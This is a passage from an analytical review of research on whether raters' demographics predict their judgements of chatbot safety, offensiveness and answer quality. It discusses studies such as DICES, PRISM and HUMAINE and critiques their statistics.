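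The paper also raises the possibility that people with unusual profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. This would also explain why attributes helped most with them. But then it's hard to see why the identity number would work so much better than the profile, so the name-tag explanation seems more likely.

A weakness of the test on new raters is that the model learned from few people in the safety and offensiveness tasks. The safety task had 86 raters for training and 25 for testing, and the offensiveness task had 183 and 53. Eighty-six people are too few to learn reliably how four attributes affect ratings, let alone how combinations of them do. The sentiment task provides stronger evidence because it had 1,036 raters for training and 297 for testing, and attributes gave no meaningful gain there either.

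Orlikowski and colleagues point out that a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues found the reverse. In that study, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while predictions that used identity numbers were worse than those from the text alone. Differences in the data or the models may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has established which.

The 2025 results ruled out two possible explanations for the null result of 2023, at least for these tasks and for raters in the US. The null result could have come from using single attributes, or from comparing groups with individual histories that already contained the same information. The 2025 tests addressed the first possibility by combining four attributes and the second by using previously unseen raters.

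### Group differences in judgements of chatbot safety

Several teams have nevertheless found clear differences between groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed analyses. It covers 1,340 conversations from a collection now known as DICES, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Between 60 and 104 people rated the safety of each conversation. There were 252 raters in total and about 101,000 pairs of a rater and a conversation. Raters in the US and India judged 990 conversations, and raters in the US alone judged the other 350.

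Each rater answered between 16 and 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last message. A single "unsafe" answer made the whole rating unsafe. This rule is cautious, but it makes the overall rating depend heavily on how readily a rater answers "unsafe".

Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. About 36% of 25 white raters called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence in the US explains the gap.

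In this example, knowing a rater's race improves the guess. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 raters would be right about 52% of the time, while guessing "unsafe" only for Black raters would be right about 67%. That is a large gain, but the researchers chose the example to illustrate disagreement. In a set of 350 conversations, chance alone would produce a gap this large between groups of this size about seven times.

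To look for patterns across all the conversations, they used Bayesian multilevel models. These are mixed-effects models, here with random effects for raters and conversations, that give a range of plausible values for each effect, with probabilities attached. The researchers compared a model in which attributes simply add up with one in which race can change the effect of the others:

$$\text{rating} \sim \text{race} \times (\text{gender} + \text{age} + \text{education} + \text{phase}) + \text{rater} + \text{conversation}$$

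Phase is the round of data collection in which the rating took place.

Race and gender had a clear effect in combination, although gender alone did not and race alone did not for most groups. In the model's estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either gender. Averaging over gender or ethnicity would hide much of this variation. Researchers call such patterns intersectional, after Crenshaw's 1989 argument that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face discrimination that no single membership explains.

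Age had an effect of its own, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section reports fewer "safe" ratings from older cohorts, while the discussion reports that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

Some of the most striking findings come from very few raters. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones, compared with 11 points for white raters. Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were also an estimated 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content. But these estimates come from a study with only ten Indigenous raters, and the 95% interval for the second runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the true difference could be very large or zero.

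Homan and colleagues also removed 31 raters as unreliable, partly because some disagreed with the other raters unusually often. They checked each case by hand, and careless raters would certainly have made the results worse. But a filter like this may also remove people with sincere but uncommon views, which would make individual differences look smaller than they are.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested whether demographics help explain why raters split into opposing camps over toxicity and hate speech. Ethnicity was linked to these splits in all but one of the data sets, and African American raters were prominent among the groups involved. In the only data set that recorded whether raters were transgender, transgender raters had the most polarised ratings. Like the safety findings, these results show that groups differ on some texts, but a significance test doesn't measure how well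 group membership predicts an individual's ratings.

How well demographics predict these ratings probably depends a lot on the content. Homan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sap and colleagues, in which raters' demographics were related to whether they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive. The relationship was weaker for vulgar posts and for posts in African-American English. A data set of mostly ordinary rude posts may therefore show almost no effect of raters' race, even if their race matters a good deal for the small share of posts about race.

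### Whether combinations of attributes help

There is fairly good evidence that combining demographic attributes can reveal groups whose average ratings differ, such as South Asian women. So far, though, combinations have not made individual raters much easier to predict.

Homan and colleagues found that letting race interact with the other attributes raised marginal R² from 0.281 to 0.297. Conditional R², which also includes the model's estimated effects for each rater and conversation, stayed at 0.604. The researchers say that the models with and without these interactions had roughly the same predictive power.

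(The 0.281 looks ten times larger than most of Hu and Collier's figures, but it is not a measure of demographics alone. It also includes the phase of data collection. The last phase used different conversations, more of them unsafe, and mostly different raters, and Homan and colleagues found that phase was related to the largest differences in ratings.)

They also estimated how well each model would predict ratings it had not used, scored by the total log probability the model gives to people's actual ratings. Interactions improved the score from −47,374 to −47,349. Spread over tens of thousands of ratings, that improvement of 25 raises the typical probability of an actual rating by less than a tenth of a percent. The comparison left out single ratings rather than whole people, so it doesn't measure how well combinations of attributes predict the ratings of someone new.

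Small groups make the problem worse. The 252 raters included 24 in the East Asian category, men and women together, so the finding about East Asian women may depend on about a dozen people. That may be enough to notice a surprising average, but not to learn how East Asian women of different ages react to different kinds of conversation, which better individual predictions would require.

Newer studies have larger and better balanced samples. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes DIVE, a data set in which 636 people rated the safety of AI-generated images. The researchers tracked how many ratings each image received from raters with each combination of three demographic attributes. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed DIVE and seven other data sets on safety and offensive content, including the 990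 DICES conversations and part of PRISM.

They first measured how much raters in each data set differed in overall strictness, and then how much of that variance age, gender and (where available) ethnicity explained. These attributes explained 5.25% of the variance on average: 8.9% for DIVE, 7.4% for DICES and 0.8% for D3CODE, which contains offensiveness ratings from about 4,300 people in more than ten countries. Adding these attributes gave a statistically significant improvement in fit in six of the eight data sets.

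Groups differ in strictness, but about 95% of the variation in strictness between people remains after the model accounts for these attributes. The effect is an even smaller share of the total variance in ratings. If strictness accounted for a fifth of that total, demographics would explain about 1% of the total through strictness.

Saakyan and colleagues then asked whether demographics have different effects in different cultures, such as whether young women in Latin America judge content differently from young women in East Asia, beyond any general difference between the regions. Allowing for this improved the model in only one of the eight data sets, D3CODE, where it reduced the variance in strictness by a further 3%. D3CODE was also the largest data set and the only one to balance gender and age within each cultural region, so the effect may have gone undetected in the other seven. Better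 data might well reveal more effects like this, but since the reduction was modest even in D3CODE, they seem unlikely to improve individual prediction much.

Political views may combine with age in a similar way. *Who and What?* (2026) reports a search for features of texts and raters that reliably predicted ratings. In two data sets, one of offensive comments and one of hate speech, no rater attribute was a reliable predictor on its own. In the hate-speech data, 11 of the 15 reliable predictors were features of the text. But age and ideology did interact. Among strongly conservative raters, older people gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger people, while among strong liberals the pattern was reversed.

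A simple regression misses this kind of reversal, and probably other patterns too. But even when the averages reverse, people within each of the four groups can disagree widely, so showing that combinations of attributes predict individual ratings still requires a test on new people. The sentiment task in *Beyond Demographics* is one of the better tests of this so far.

### Why averages are easier to predict

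The most direct comparison of individual and group predictions is *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), in which language models predicted ratings from DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN. Some models were given only the text. Others were also given several of the rater's attributes, and a third version first had to reason about how someone with those attributes might react.

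The researchers scored predictions for individuals by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on offensive and on non-offensive ratings. Random guessing scores 0.5. Without extra training, the models scored 0.587 from the text alone, 0.589 with the profile, and 0.588 with the profile and the reasoning step. After training, they scored 0.583 from the text alone, and adding the profile lowered this slightly to 0.580, or to 0.565 with the reasoning step.

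Predictions of averages improved much more. Wang and colleagues compared each group's average predicted rating with its actual average. For untrained models, the profile reduced the mean squared error from 0.263 to 0.230. The error for the average across all raters of a text fell from 0.191 to 0.132.

Simple statistics explain most of the contrast. Suppose $n$ people rate a text. Write $\bar{y}$ for their average rating, $\bar{p}$ for the average that their profiles would lead us to expect, and $\hat{y}$ for the model's prediction. If individual deviations are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

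$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}-\bar{y})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}-\bar{p})^2\big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A demographic profile can only reduce the first term on the right. Suppose 30% of people in a group call a comment offensive, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.21$, and knowing the group cuts the first term from 0.010 to 0.005. For one person, the total error falls from 0.220 to 0.215, a reduction of about 2%. For the average of 20 people, it falls from about 0.021 to 0.016, a reduction of almost a quarter. The demographic information is the same in both cases, but averaging removes most of the individual variation that the model can't predict.

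This helps explain why some studies find clear group differences while others find almost no gain in predicting individuals' ratings. Demographic information is more useful for predicting how a large group will respond on average than how one person will.

The improvement for all raters together is harder to interpret, because differences between groups should mostly cancel out in an overall average. Wang and colleagues found that models without profiles predicted too much agreement. These models predicted that fewer than one person in ten would object to 37.1% of the texts, but the actual share of such texts was 16.8%. With profiles, the predicted share fell to 26.9%. Describing different people seems to have led the models to predict a wider range of reactions. Random profiles might have produced some of the same improvement. If so, that part would reflect a correction of the models' overconfidence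 and would not be evidence that they captured differences between the groups.

Balanced accuracies just below 0.6 are also poor, and stronger models might extract more from the same profiles, so it helps that Wang and colleagues measured the ratings directly as well. They calculated how much of the variation among people who rated the same text lay between groups, correcting for the share expected by chance. No single attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

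These calculations compare ratings within each text, so they can detect when groups object to different things, which Hu and Collier's regression could not. However, they cover only one attribute at a time, and combinations of attributes could in principle explain more.

Customisation depends on those differences over particular texts, and the models predicted them poorly. Japanese raters were generally less likely than others to call a text offensive. But in one case, a model that reasoned about the rater's background correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would object to a text on a historically sensitive subject that most people found acceptable. Wang and colleagues measured how often models correctly predicted the direction of such differences, after adjusting for each group's general strictness. Only the untrained models with the reasoning step did significantly better than chance,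 by less than four percentage points.

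## Ratings of chatbot answers in the PRISM study

PRISM participants chose between chatbot answers to their own questions, which is closer to how people use chatbots than judging whether a tweet is offensive. When Kirk and colleagues released the dataset in 2024, they believed it was the first to link such choices to a detailed survey of the people making them. Much of the later work on demographics and chatbot preferences reuses it.

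### Who took part and what they did

Kirk and colleagues collected the data in late November and December 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 1,500 participants lived in 38 countries, and all spoke English. The researchers recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US, roughly matching the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas to stop any one region from dominating. The sample still leans white, Western and educated.

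After the survey, each participant was meant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. The 8,011 conversations produced 68,371 scored answers, or about 45 per person.

The 21 models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and small open models such as Zephyr 7B. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not tire. This also removed most of the variation in length and detail, which people may well disagree about. Some of these models refused questions or made mistakes that current ones wouldn't, so the ratings partly reflect people's reactions to faults that have since become rarer.

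### Who asks about what

Kirk and colleagues first checked whether people from different demographic groups start conversations about different topics. They used software to sort the opening messages by meaning, which placed about 70% in 22 topics. For each topic, they ran a regression to predict whether a message belonged to it, based on the writer's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, and the type of conversation.

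About 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants did. People from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

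These differences are real but fairly small in absolute terms, because each topic is rare. Abortion accounts for 2.0% of opening messages, and gender and LGBTQ+ identity for 3.6%. A group that raised abortion twice as often as average would still open 96% of its conversations with something else.

A finer comparison found even less separation. The researchers grouped messages that were nearly identical in meaning and measured how mixed each cluster's authors were, using entropy, which is 0 when everyone belongs to the same category and rises as the categories even out. For a cluster of size $k$, they compared the entropy $H(d)$ of each attribute $d$ with the average $H_{\text{exp}}(d,k)$ for random clusters of the same size, and added up the results:

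$$H_{\text{total}} = \sum_{d} \left( \frac{H(d)}{H_{\text{exp}}(d,k)} - 1 \right)$$

A total of zero or more means that the people who wrote a cluster's messages are at least as varied as a typical random draw, which was true of 84% of the clusters. In the cluster of messages asking whether God exists, seven authors were religious and seven were not. Kirk and colleagues also found that people still disagreed about answers to effectively the same question, so differences in what people ask can't explain all the disagreement.

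### Which models each group preferred

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues compared the answers to each opening message in pairs. A model won if its answer scored more than five points higher than the other model's. They then imagined a walker moving from model to model, usually towards one that tended to beat the current one. A model's final score is the share of time the walker would spend at it. Beating a strong opponent raises this score more than beating a weak one, and the score does not depend on how generous a rater is.

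Some rankings shifted a lot between groups. PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and badly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Rankings from small groups are unstable, so a move of seven places out of 21 may be partly noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the top ten models had nearly equal chances of ranking first. The UK and US samples make up about 600 of the 1,500 participants, so the African and Asian groups must be fairly small. One could estimate how much of the shift in their rankings is noise by drawing random groups of the same size and counting how often a model moves seven places.

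PRISM also has little data on each participant. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, most of them only once or twice. That is enough to rank the models for a large group but not for one person.

Kirk and colleagues then asked what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew random samples of people from the UK or US, took the model each sample rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited others. In the US data, models chosen only by men tended to suit the whole population less well than models chosen by a representative sample. Models chosen by 100 white people suited the population slightly better on average than those chosen by a representative sample of 100, but they suited non-white people less well.

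The same analysis also found wide disagreement that no choice of model could remove. Even the most popular model in the US won only about 45% of the time when a participant saw it alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The answer features in the regression also explained little, together accounting for 6% of the variance in scores. Participants gave higher scores to longer answers, numbered lists and answers that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." The remaining variance includes the effects of factual quality, how generously each person used the slider, personal taste and noise, which this regression doesn't separate.

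### The confound between group and prompt

In all these comparisons of group rankings, participants wrote their own prompts, so a group may rank a model lower because it asked that model different questions. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens, a topic GPT-4 might handle poorly. GPT-4 would then rank lower among men even if men and women wanted the same things from an answer.

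Let $p_{gt}$ be the share of group $g$'s prompts that concern topic $t$, and $s_{gtm}$ the average score that group gives model $m$ on that topic. The gap between groups $g$ and $h$ in their overall scores for the model is then

$$\bar{s}_{gm} - \bar{s}_{hm} = \sum_t (p_{gt} - p_{ht})\, s_{htm} + \sum_t p_{gt}\,(s_{gtm} - s_{htm})$$

The first sum comes from asking about different topics. Only the second can reflect a difference in taste, because it comes from scoring answers on the same topic differently.

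The first sum alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose everyone gives model A 40 points for answers about aliens and 70 for answers about recipes, and gives model B 60 for both. If half of one group's questions are about aliens and the rest are about recipes, the group's average is 55 for A and 60 for B. If only a tenth of another group's questions are about aliens, its average is 67 for A and 60 for B, so the two groups prefer different models even though their members would score every answer the same.

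PRISM's design partly controls for differences in what groups ask. The models being compared all answer the same message, so a group that asks harder questions doesn't put any one model at a disadvantage. For the rankings, the researchers also used a balanced subset of 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations, in which each person contributed equal numbers of each conversation type. But this doesn't correct for differences in topic within a type. Two people can both choose a "controversial" subject, one asking about abortion and the other about immigration, and some models will be better at one topic than the other.

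Sorting conversations by topic would not ensure that groups rate similar answers, because the way people phrase a question also changes the answers they get. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, found that respectful messages in PRISM tended to get more respectful answers, and personal stories tended to get more personal stories in return. Toxicity in the user's message was the strongest predictor of toxicity in the answer, although toxic messages also got more compassionate answers. If one group writes more bluntly than another, its members will be rating blunter answers.

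A developer choosing a single model for a country may not care whether it does well there because of people's tastes or because of the questions they ask. The difference is crucial for customisation, because the model already has the user's question. If groups differ only in what they ask, knowing a user's group adds nothing.

### Traits of constructive answers

One way to reduce the problem is to look at features of the answers instead of model names. Kyrychenko and colleagues did this with 7,960 English-language PRISM conversations by 1,394 people. They ran the answers through Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a text shows a given trait. The traits were affinity, compassion, curiosity, respect, personal storytelling, toxicity, and a combination of reasoning and nuance. They then used mixed-effects regressions to predict which answer participants scored highest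 and what score they gave each answer.

Reasoning and nuance were the strongest predictors of success. The paper reports that raising this measure by 10 percentage points raises an answer's odds of coming first by 18%, but that figure seems to come from a faulty conversion. The reported coefficient is 1.036, so an increase of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1036}$, a rise of about 11%. The same correction gives about 8% for unguided conversations, 14% for those about values and 16% for controversial ones, so the effect was roughly twice as large in controversial conversations as in unguided ones.

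A further regression tested whether these preferences varied with the rater's age, gender, ethnicity or wish for an AI that reflects their own values. Customisation needs group-by-item differences of this kind. People under 45 gave lower scores than older people to toxic answers and answers with personal stories. People who wanted AI to reflect their values cared less about reasoning and nuance and more about curiosity, meaning answers that asked follow-up questions. Kyrychenko and colleagues report no such differences by gender or ethnicity.

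That is some evidence that broad demographic groups mostly want the same things from an answer, but the test could have missed a lot. It divided people into male and non-male, white and non-white, and under and over 45. "Non-white" puts a Nigerian and a Korean in the same category. The researchers also required a Bayes factor of 100, so a difference counted only if the data favoured it by about 100 to 1. The paper doesn't report how much knowing a person's age improves predictions of their choices, so even the differences it found may be of little use for predicting what an individual will prefer.

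People who wrote more toxic messages also gave higher scores to toxic answers. Gender and ethnicity were not informative in this way. A model can detect toxic messages from the conversation, without demographic information.

### What people asked for in writing

The instructions that participants wrote for an ideal AI avoid the confound, because everyone answered the same question before any conversation began. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded all 1,500 replies. One researcher read each reply and marked whether the participant asked for, rejected or was ambivalent about each of about 50 values, such as politeness or creativity.

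Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by warmth and friendliness at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and protection from harm at 21%. Some wishes conflicted. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected.

People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted to hear from all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted facts that were unpopular or politically incorrect. Two people who both asked for truth could therefore prefer opposite answers about vaccines.

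Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked for group differences in 13 of the values. The clearest ones, after allowing for the other attributes, were these:

| Group | Wish | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Warmth and friendliness | −12.5 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | +11 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Careful, critical thinking | +12 |
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13 |
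| Germanic Europe | Careful, critical thinking | +21 |
| Nordic countries | Customisation | +19 |

Wishes differed by group. The paper gives no R², but a rough estimate is possible for gender. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, a gap of 12.5 points around an average of 23% means that about 30% of women and 17% of men asked for warmth. Gender would then explain about 2% of the variance in that wish, and the best guess for any man or woman would still be that they didn't ask for it.

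Truthfulness is a partial exception. Close to half of all participants asked for it, so a small difference between groups can change the best guess about whether someone did. The best guess is "yes" for people with graduate degrees and "no" for Latin Americans, and each is right roughly 60% of the time. That is still a poor basis for deciding how an AI should speak to somebody.

Even these modest differences are uncertain. The researchers describe the results as exploratory because they ran the regressions without prior hypotheses. They also used the same data to choose which categories to keep and to estimate their effects, which makes the p-values too small. The largest differences tend to come from the fewest people. Among the 207 participants who clearly wanted or clearly rejected a human-like AI, those from Germanic Europe were 43 percentage points less likely to want one, but the 95%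 confidence interval runs from 6 to 80 points. The regressions did not include religion or ethnicity.

On the other hand, crude measurement could have hidden some real differences. A second person coded a tenth of the replies, and the two coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate (κ = 0.49, where 1 is perfect). Random coding errors make groups look more alike than they are. The replies also averaged only about 40 words, and a person who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted.

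In PRISM, people's written wishes seem to predict their choices only weakly. Kirk and colleagues found weak correlations between how important people said a quality was in the survey and how much they later said it influenced their choice of answer. Chen and colleagues' later reanalysis suggested the same. People may also be unable to act on what they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found that 12 contained factual claims and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors.

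### Answers to personal dilemmas

Another way to avoid the confound is to have everyone rate answers to prompts that someone else wrote. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) analysed such ratings from *Language Model Council* (2024), a project in which language models and people judged answers to 100 personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for a loan when money is already short. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied offensiveness.)

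The human raters made just over 1,300 pairwise comparisons among answers from nine models. They also reported their age, gender, country, education and use of AI, and filled in a questionnaire that measured cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings). The researchers split the raters at the median into high-empathy and low-empathy groups and ranked the models separately for each group.

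Claude 3 Opus came first overall. Llama 3 70B came fifth overall but ranked in the top two among raters with high empathy, while Qwen1.5 110B ranked in the top two among those with low empathy. Consistent with this, raters called Llama's answers emotionally intelligent in 82% of cases and Qwen's in 58%. Llama used few emotional words, but it often devoted half an answer to acknowledging the person's feelings before giving advice.

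The demographic differences also appeared large. Qwen1.5 110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but the study included 181 British raters and only 26 Americans. If everyone made a similar number of comparisons, the Americans made about 160, or roughly 20 for each model compared with the reference model. A model that wins half its comparisons on average could easily win anywhere from 6 to 14 out of 20, so a difference of several places may be due to chance.

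The paper's explanation of the national gap is also inconsistent. It attributes British raters' lower ranking of Qwen to their higher empathy, but its table shows that the American raters scored higher on both kinds of empathy. If the table is right, the more empathic group ranked Qwen higher, the opposite of the pattern among individuals.

Gender fits the empathy account better, because women scored higher on empathy than men on average and also ranked Llama higher. But gender poorly predicts an individual's empathy. Based on the reported averages and spreads, it explains about 2% of the variance in cognitive empathy and 4% in affective empathy. If empathy drives these preferences, a developer who used gender as a substitute for it would misjudge many people.

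Wang and colleagues compared only group rankings and did not test whether a rater's gender, country or empathy score helps predict that rater's choices. *Language Model Council* reports that human raters agreed with each other 51.9% of the time. If that means picking the same side of a pair, they agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Low agreement could come from personal taste, from answers too similar to tell apart, or from groups with opposing preferences, and group rankings alone are not enough to determine which.

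## Why model rankings differ between groups while individuals stay hard to predict

Small groups made it hard to tell how much of the movement in PRISM's rankings was real. HUMAINE has many more people per group. Petrova and colleagues ran it at Prolific, the recruitment website that also supplied PRISM's participants. Its two main reports seem to contradict each other. In the 2026 paper, Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank can change a good deal with the age of the people judging it. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later update covering votes up to June 2026, estimates that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge models. It concludes that demographics are "mostly empty" as a proxy for the person.

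Model rankings can differ between groups even when individual choices are hard to predict, because a difference in preferences too small to help predict one person's choice can still change how models rank. However, most readers will misunderstand what the 1% measures.

### How HUMAINE ranks models

In the paper, 23,404 people compared pairs of the 28 models on topics of their own choosing, and the median conversation lasted six turns. For each pair, they picked a winner or called a tie overall and on four qualities: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust and safety. That produced 119,890 judgements, five per comparison, from about 24,000 comparisons, or barely more than one per person.

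Petrova and colleagues recruited people into 22 strata: six age groups (three in each country), eight ethnic groups and eight political groups. One person could take part in more than one stratum; a young Hispanic Democrat, for example, could take part in three. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Within each stratum, an algorithm favoured pairs of models for which the winner was hard to predict, because a comparison with a predictable winner adds little information.

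To turn the votes into rankings, the researchers used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula by allowing ties and by letting each group like a model more or less than people in general do. For models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ in the eyes of a particular rater is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j), \qquad \Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

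and the probabilities of the possible votes are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's general strength, each $u$ is a group's adjustment to that strength, and $\nu$ controls how common ties are. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three attributes on the same scale as the effect of one.

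Suppose models $i$ and $j$ are equally strong and $\nu$ is 0.22. A rater whose groups have no leaning calls a tie about 10% of the time and picks each model about 45% of the time. If the rater's groups lean towards $i$ enough to make $\eta = 0.1$, then $i$ wins 49.6% of the time and $j$ wins 40.6%. Excluding ties, $i$ wins 55% of the votes.

The adjustments are group-by-item differences, with the chatbot as the item, which is the right kind for customisation. "Hierarchical" means all the adjustments for one attribute share a parameter $\tau$, which sets their typical size. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, the post that announced the project, compares $\tau$ to a volume control. If preferences hardly vary with age, the fitted $\tau$ for age is small and every age adjustment shrinks towards zero. A few odd votes in one age band are then less likely to appear as a preference of that band. The researchers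 also weighted the groups to match US and UK census data.

The model has no term for an individual's own taste, so it makes identical predictions for two people with the same age band, ethnicity and politics. With about one comparison per person, the researchers could hardly have estimated anything finer. The paper can therefore show that groups differ, but not how much of the disagreement is between groups and how much is within them.

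### How far the rankings move

For each attribute, Petrova and colleagues measured how far a model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity.

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and also ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

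The order of the two smaller effects is less certain. In the project's first release, based on 21,352 comparisons of 27 models, ethnic groups disagreed with each other more than political groups did, the reverse of what the paper reports. Prolific also judged then that the demographic differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the rankings.

People aged 55 and over also called more ties than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% of comparisons against 9.7%). The paper describes this difference of 2.8 percentage points as a 29% rise in indecisiveness. Each age band supplied at least 3,700 comparisons, so the gap is nearly four standard errors wide, and the average tie rate almost certainly differs with age. But age is almost useless for predicting whether a particular person will call a tie. For both groups, the best guess about any one comparison is that the person will pick a winner,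 and in two equally large groups with these tie rates, age would explain about 0.2% of the variance in whether someone calls a tie.

The formula adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so it cannot represent a preference found only among older Hispanic voters, for example. The researchers checked for such interactions by looking at tie rates for pairs of attributes. The interactions accounted for 7% to 50% of the variance in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair, and the researchers consider most of them substantial.

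The interaction effects are probably much weaker than they sound. The percentages refer to variance among the tie rates of groups, not among people, and chance alone would also produce high percentages. A table of three age bands by four ethnic groups contains 12 tie rates, which can differ from one another in 11 independent ways, six of which count as interaction. If the tie rates were pure noise and the groups were equally large, the interaction would account for about 55% of the variance. For the tables in the paper, the share expected from chance ranges from 50% to 63%, and every observed share is below the one expected for its table. The largest single deviation, 8.5 points, comes from the UK table of politics by ethnicity, which includes a cell of only 26 observations, where the standard error of the tie rate is about six points.

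### Predicting which answer wins

By June 2026, HUMAINE had grown to 51 models and 50,769 votes that were not ties, from 23,707 people. Prolific used these votes to test whether software could predict a person's pick from the conversation. The predictors received features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. They were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was the same when tested on people left out of the training data.

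The team then tried several ways to improve accuracy. Using a language model that read both answers side by side changed accuracy by about a point, even when the model also received the rater's own past reasoning. Sorting people into hidden classes with different preferences did not help, and neither did any profile of the rater that Prolific had. The team also had a language model propose explanations for the votes, such as that the winning answer had cited its sources. When the team scored answers on these qualities without revealing which had won, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

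Some of the remaining 34% could be noise rather than personal taste. Prolific has not yet asked the same people to repeat the same comparisons, so it has no estimate of the noise ceiling for these votes. Some choices may also depend on information the predictors didn't have. Participants watched the answers appear in real time, and some commented on speed, which a transcript doesn't show.

Prolific gives another reason to think that 66% is close to the limit, but the argument compares a share of variance with a rate of correct guesses. Prolific found that a single factor, a general sense of which model was better, explained 65% of the variance in the five judgements people make after each conversation, and it considers the match with 66% "probably not a coincidence". By the formula for normally distributed effects given earlier, however, a predictor that explained 65% of the variance in score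 differences would get about 80% of choices right. The factor also describes how a person's five answers relate to one another, which doesn't limit how well someone else could predict them.

The update also concludes that people mostly agree about which answer is better when they pick a winner. HUMAINE can't test this directly because every participant has a different conversation, so no two people judge the same pair of answers. The accuracy of the predictors shows that some features please many people, but it doesn't show how often two people would agree if they judged the same answers.

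### What the 1% covers

The claim that demographics explain about 1% rests mainly on two measurements, and neither concerns which model people chose.

Prolific classified the judgement style of each decisive vote by comparing the overall pick with the person's verdicts on the four separate qualities. About 42% of votes were "sweeps", in which the overall winner won on every quality, or won on three and tied on the fourth. About 41% were "focus" votes, in which some qualities favoured the winner and the rest were ties. The remaining 17% were "flips", in which at least one quality favoured the loser, as when someone picks the friendlier answer while judging the other more accurate. These styles were very weakly associated with demographics (Cramér's V of about 0.05), and no group's share of any style was more than about a percentage point from the average.

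The other measurement is how much people wrote in an optional comment box, which Prolific uses as a sign of engagement. Demographic group predicted about 1% of the variation in how much they wrote.

In a further check, the five judgements related to one another in nearly the same way in every group. This suggests that young and old people, or Britons and Americans, understand the questions similarly, which makes comparisons between groups fairer, though their answers can still differ.

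So HUMAINE does not show that demographics explain 1% of the variance in people's choices between models. The true figure could be lower or higher. Prolific says the 1% is about predicting how one person will vote, which goes beyond what it measured. The best evidence on individual predictions is that rater profiles did not improve on 66%, but the update doesn't list what the profiles contained or give a separate result for demographics.

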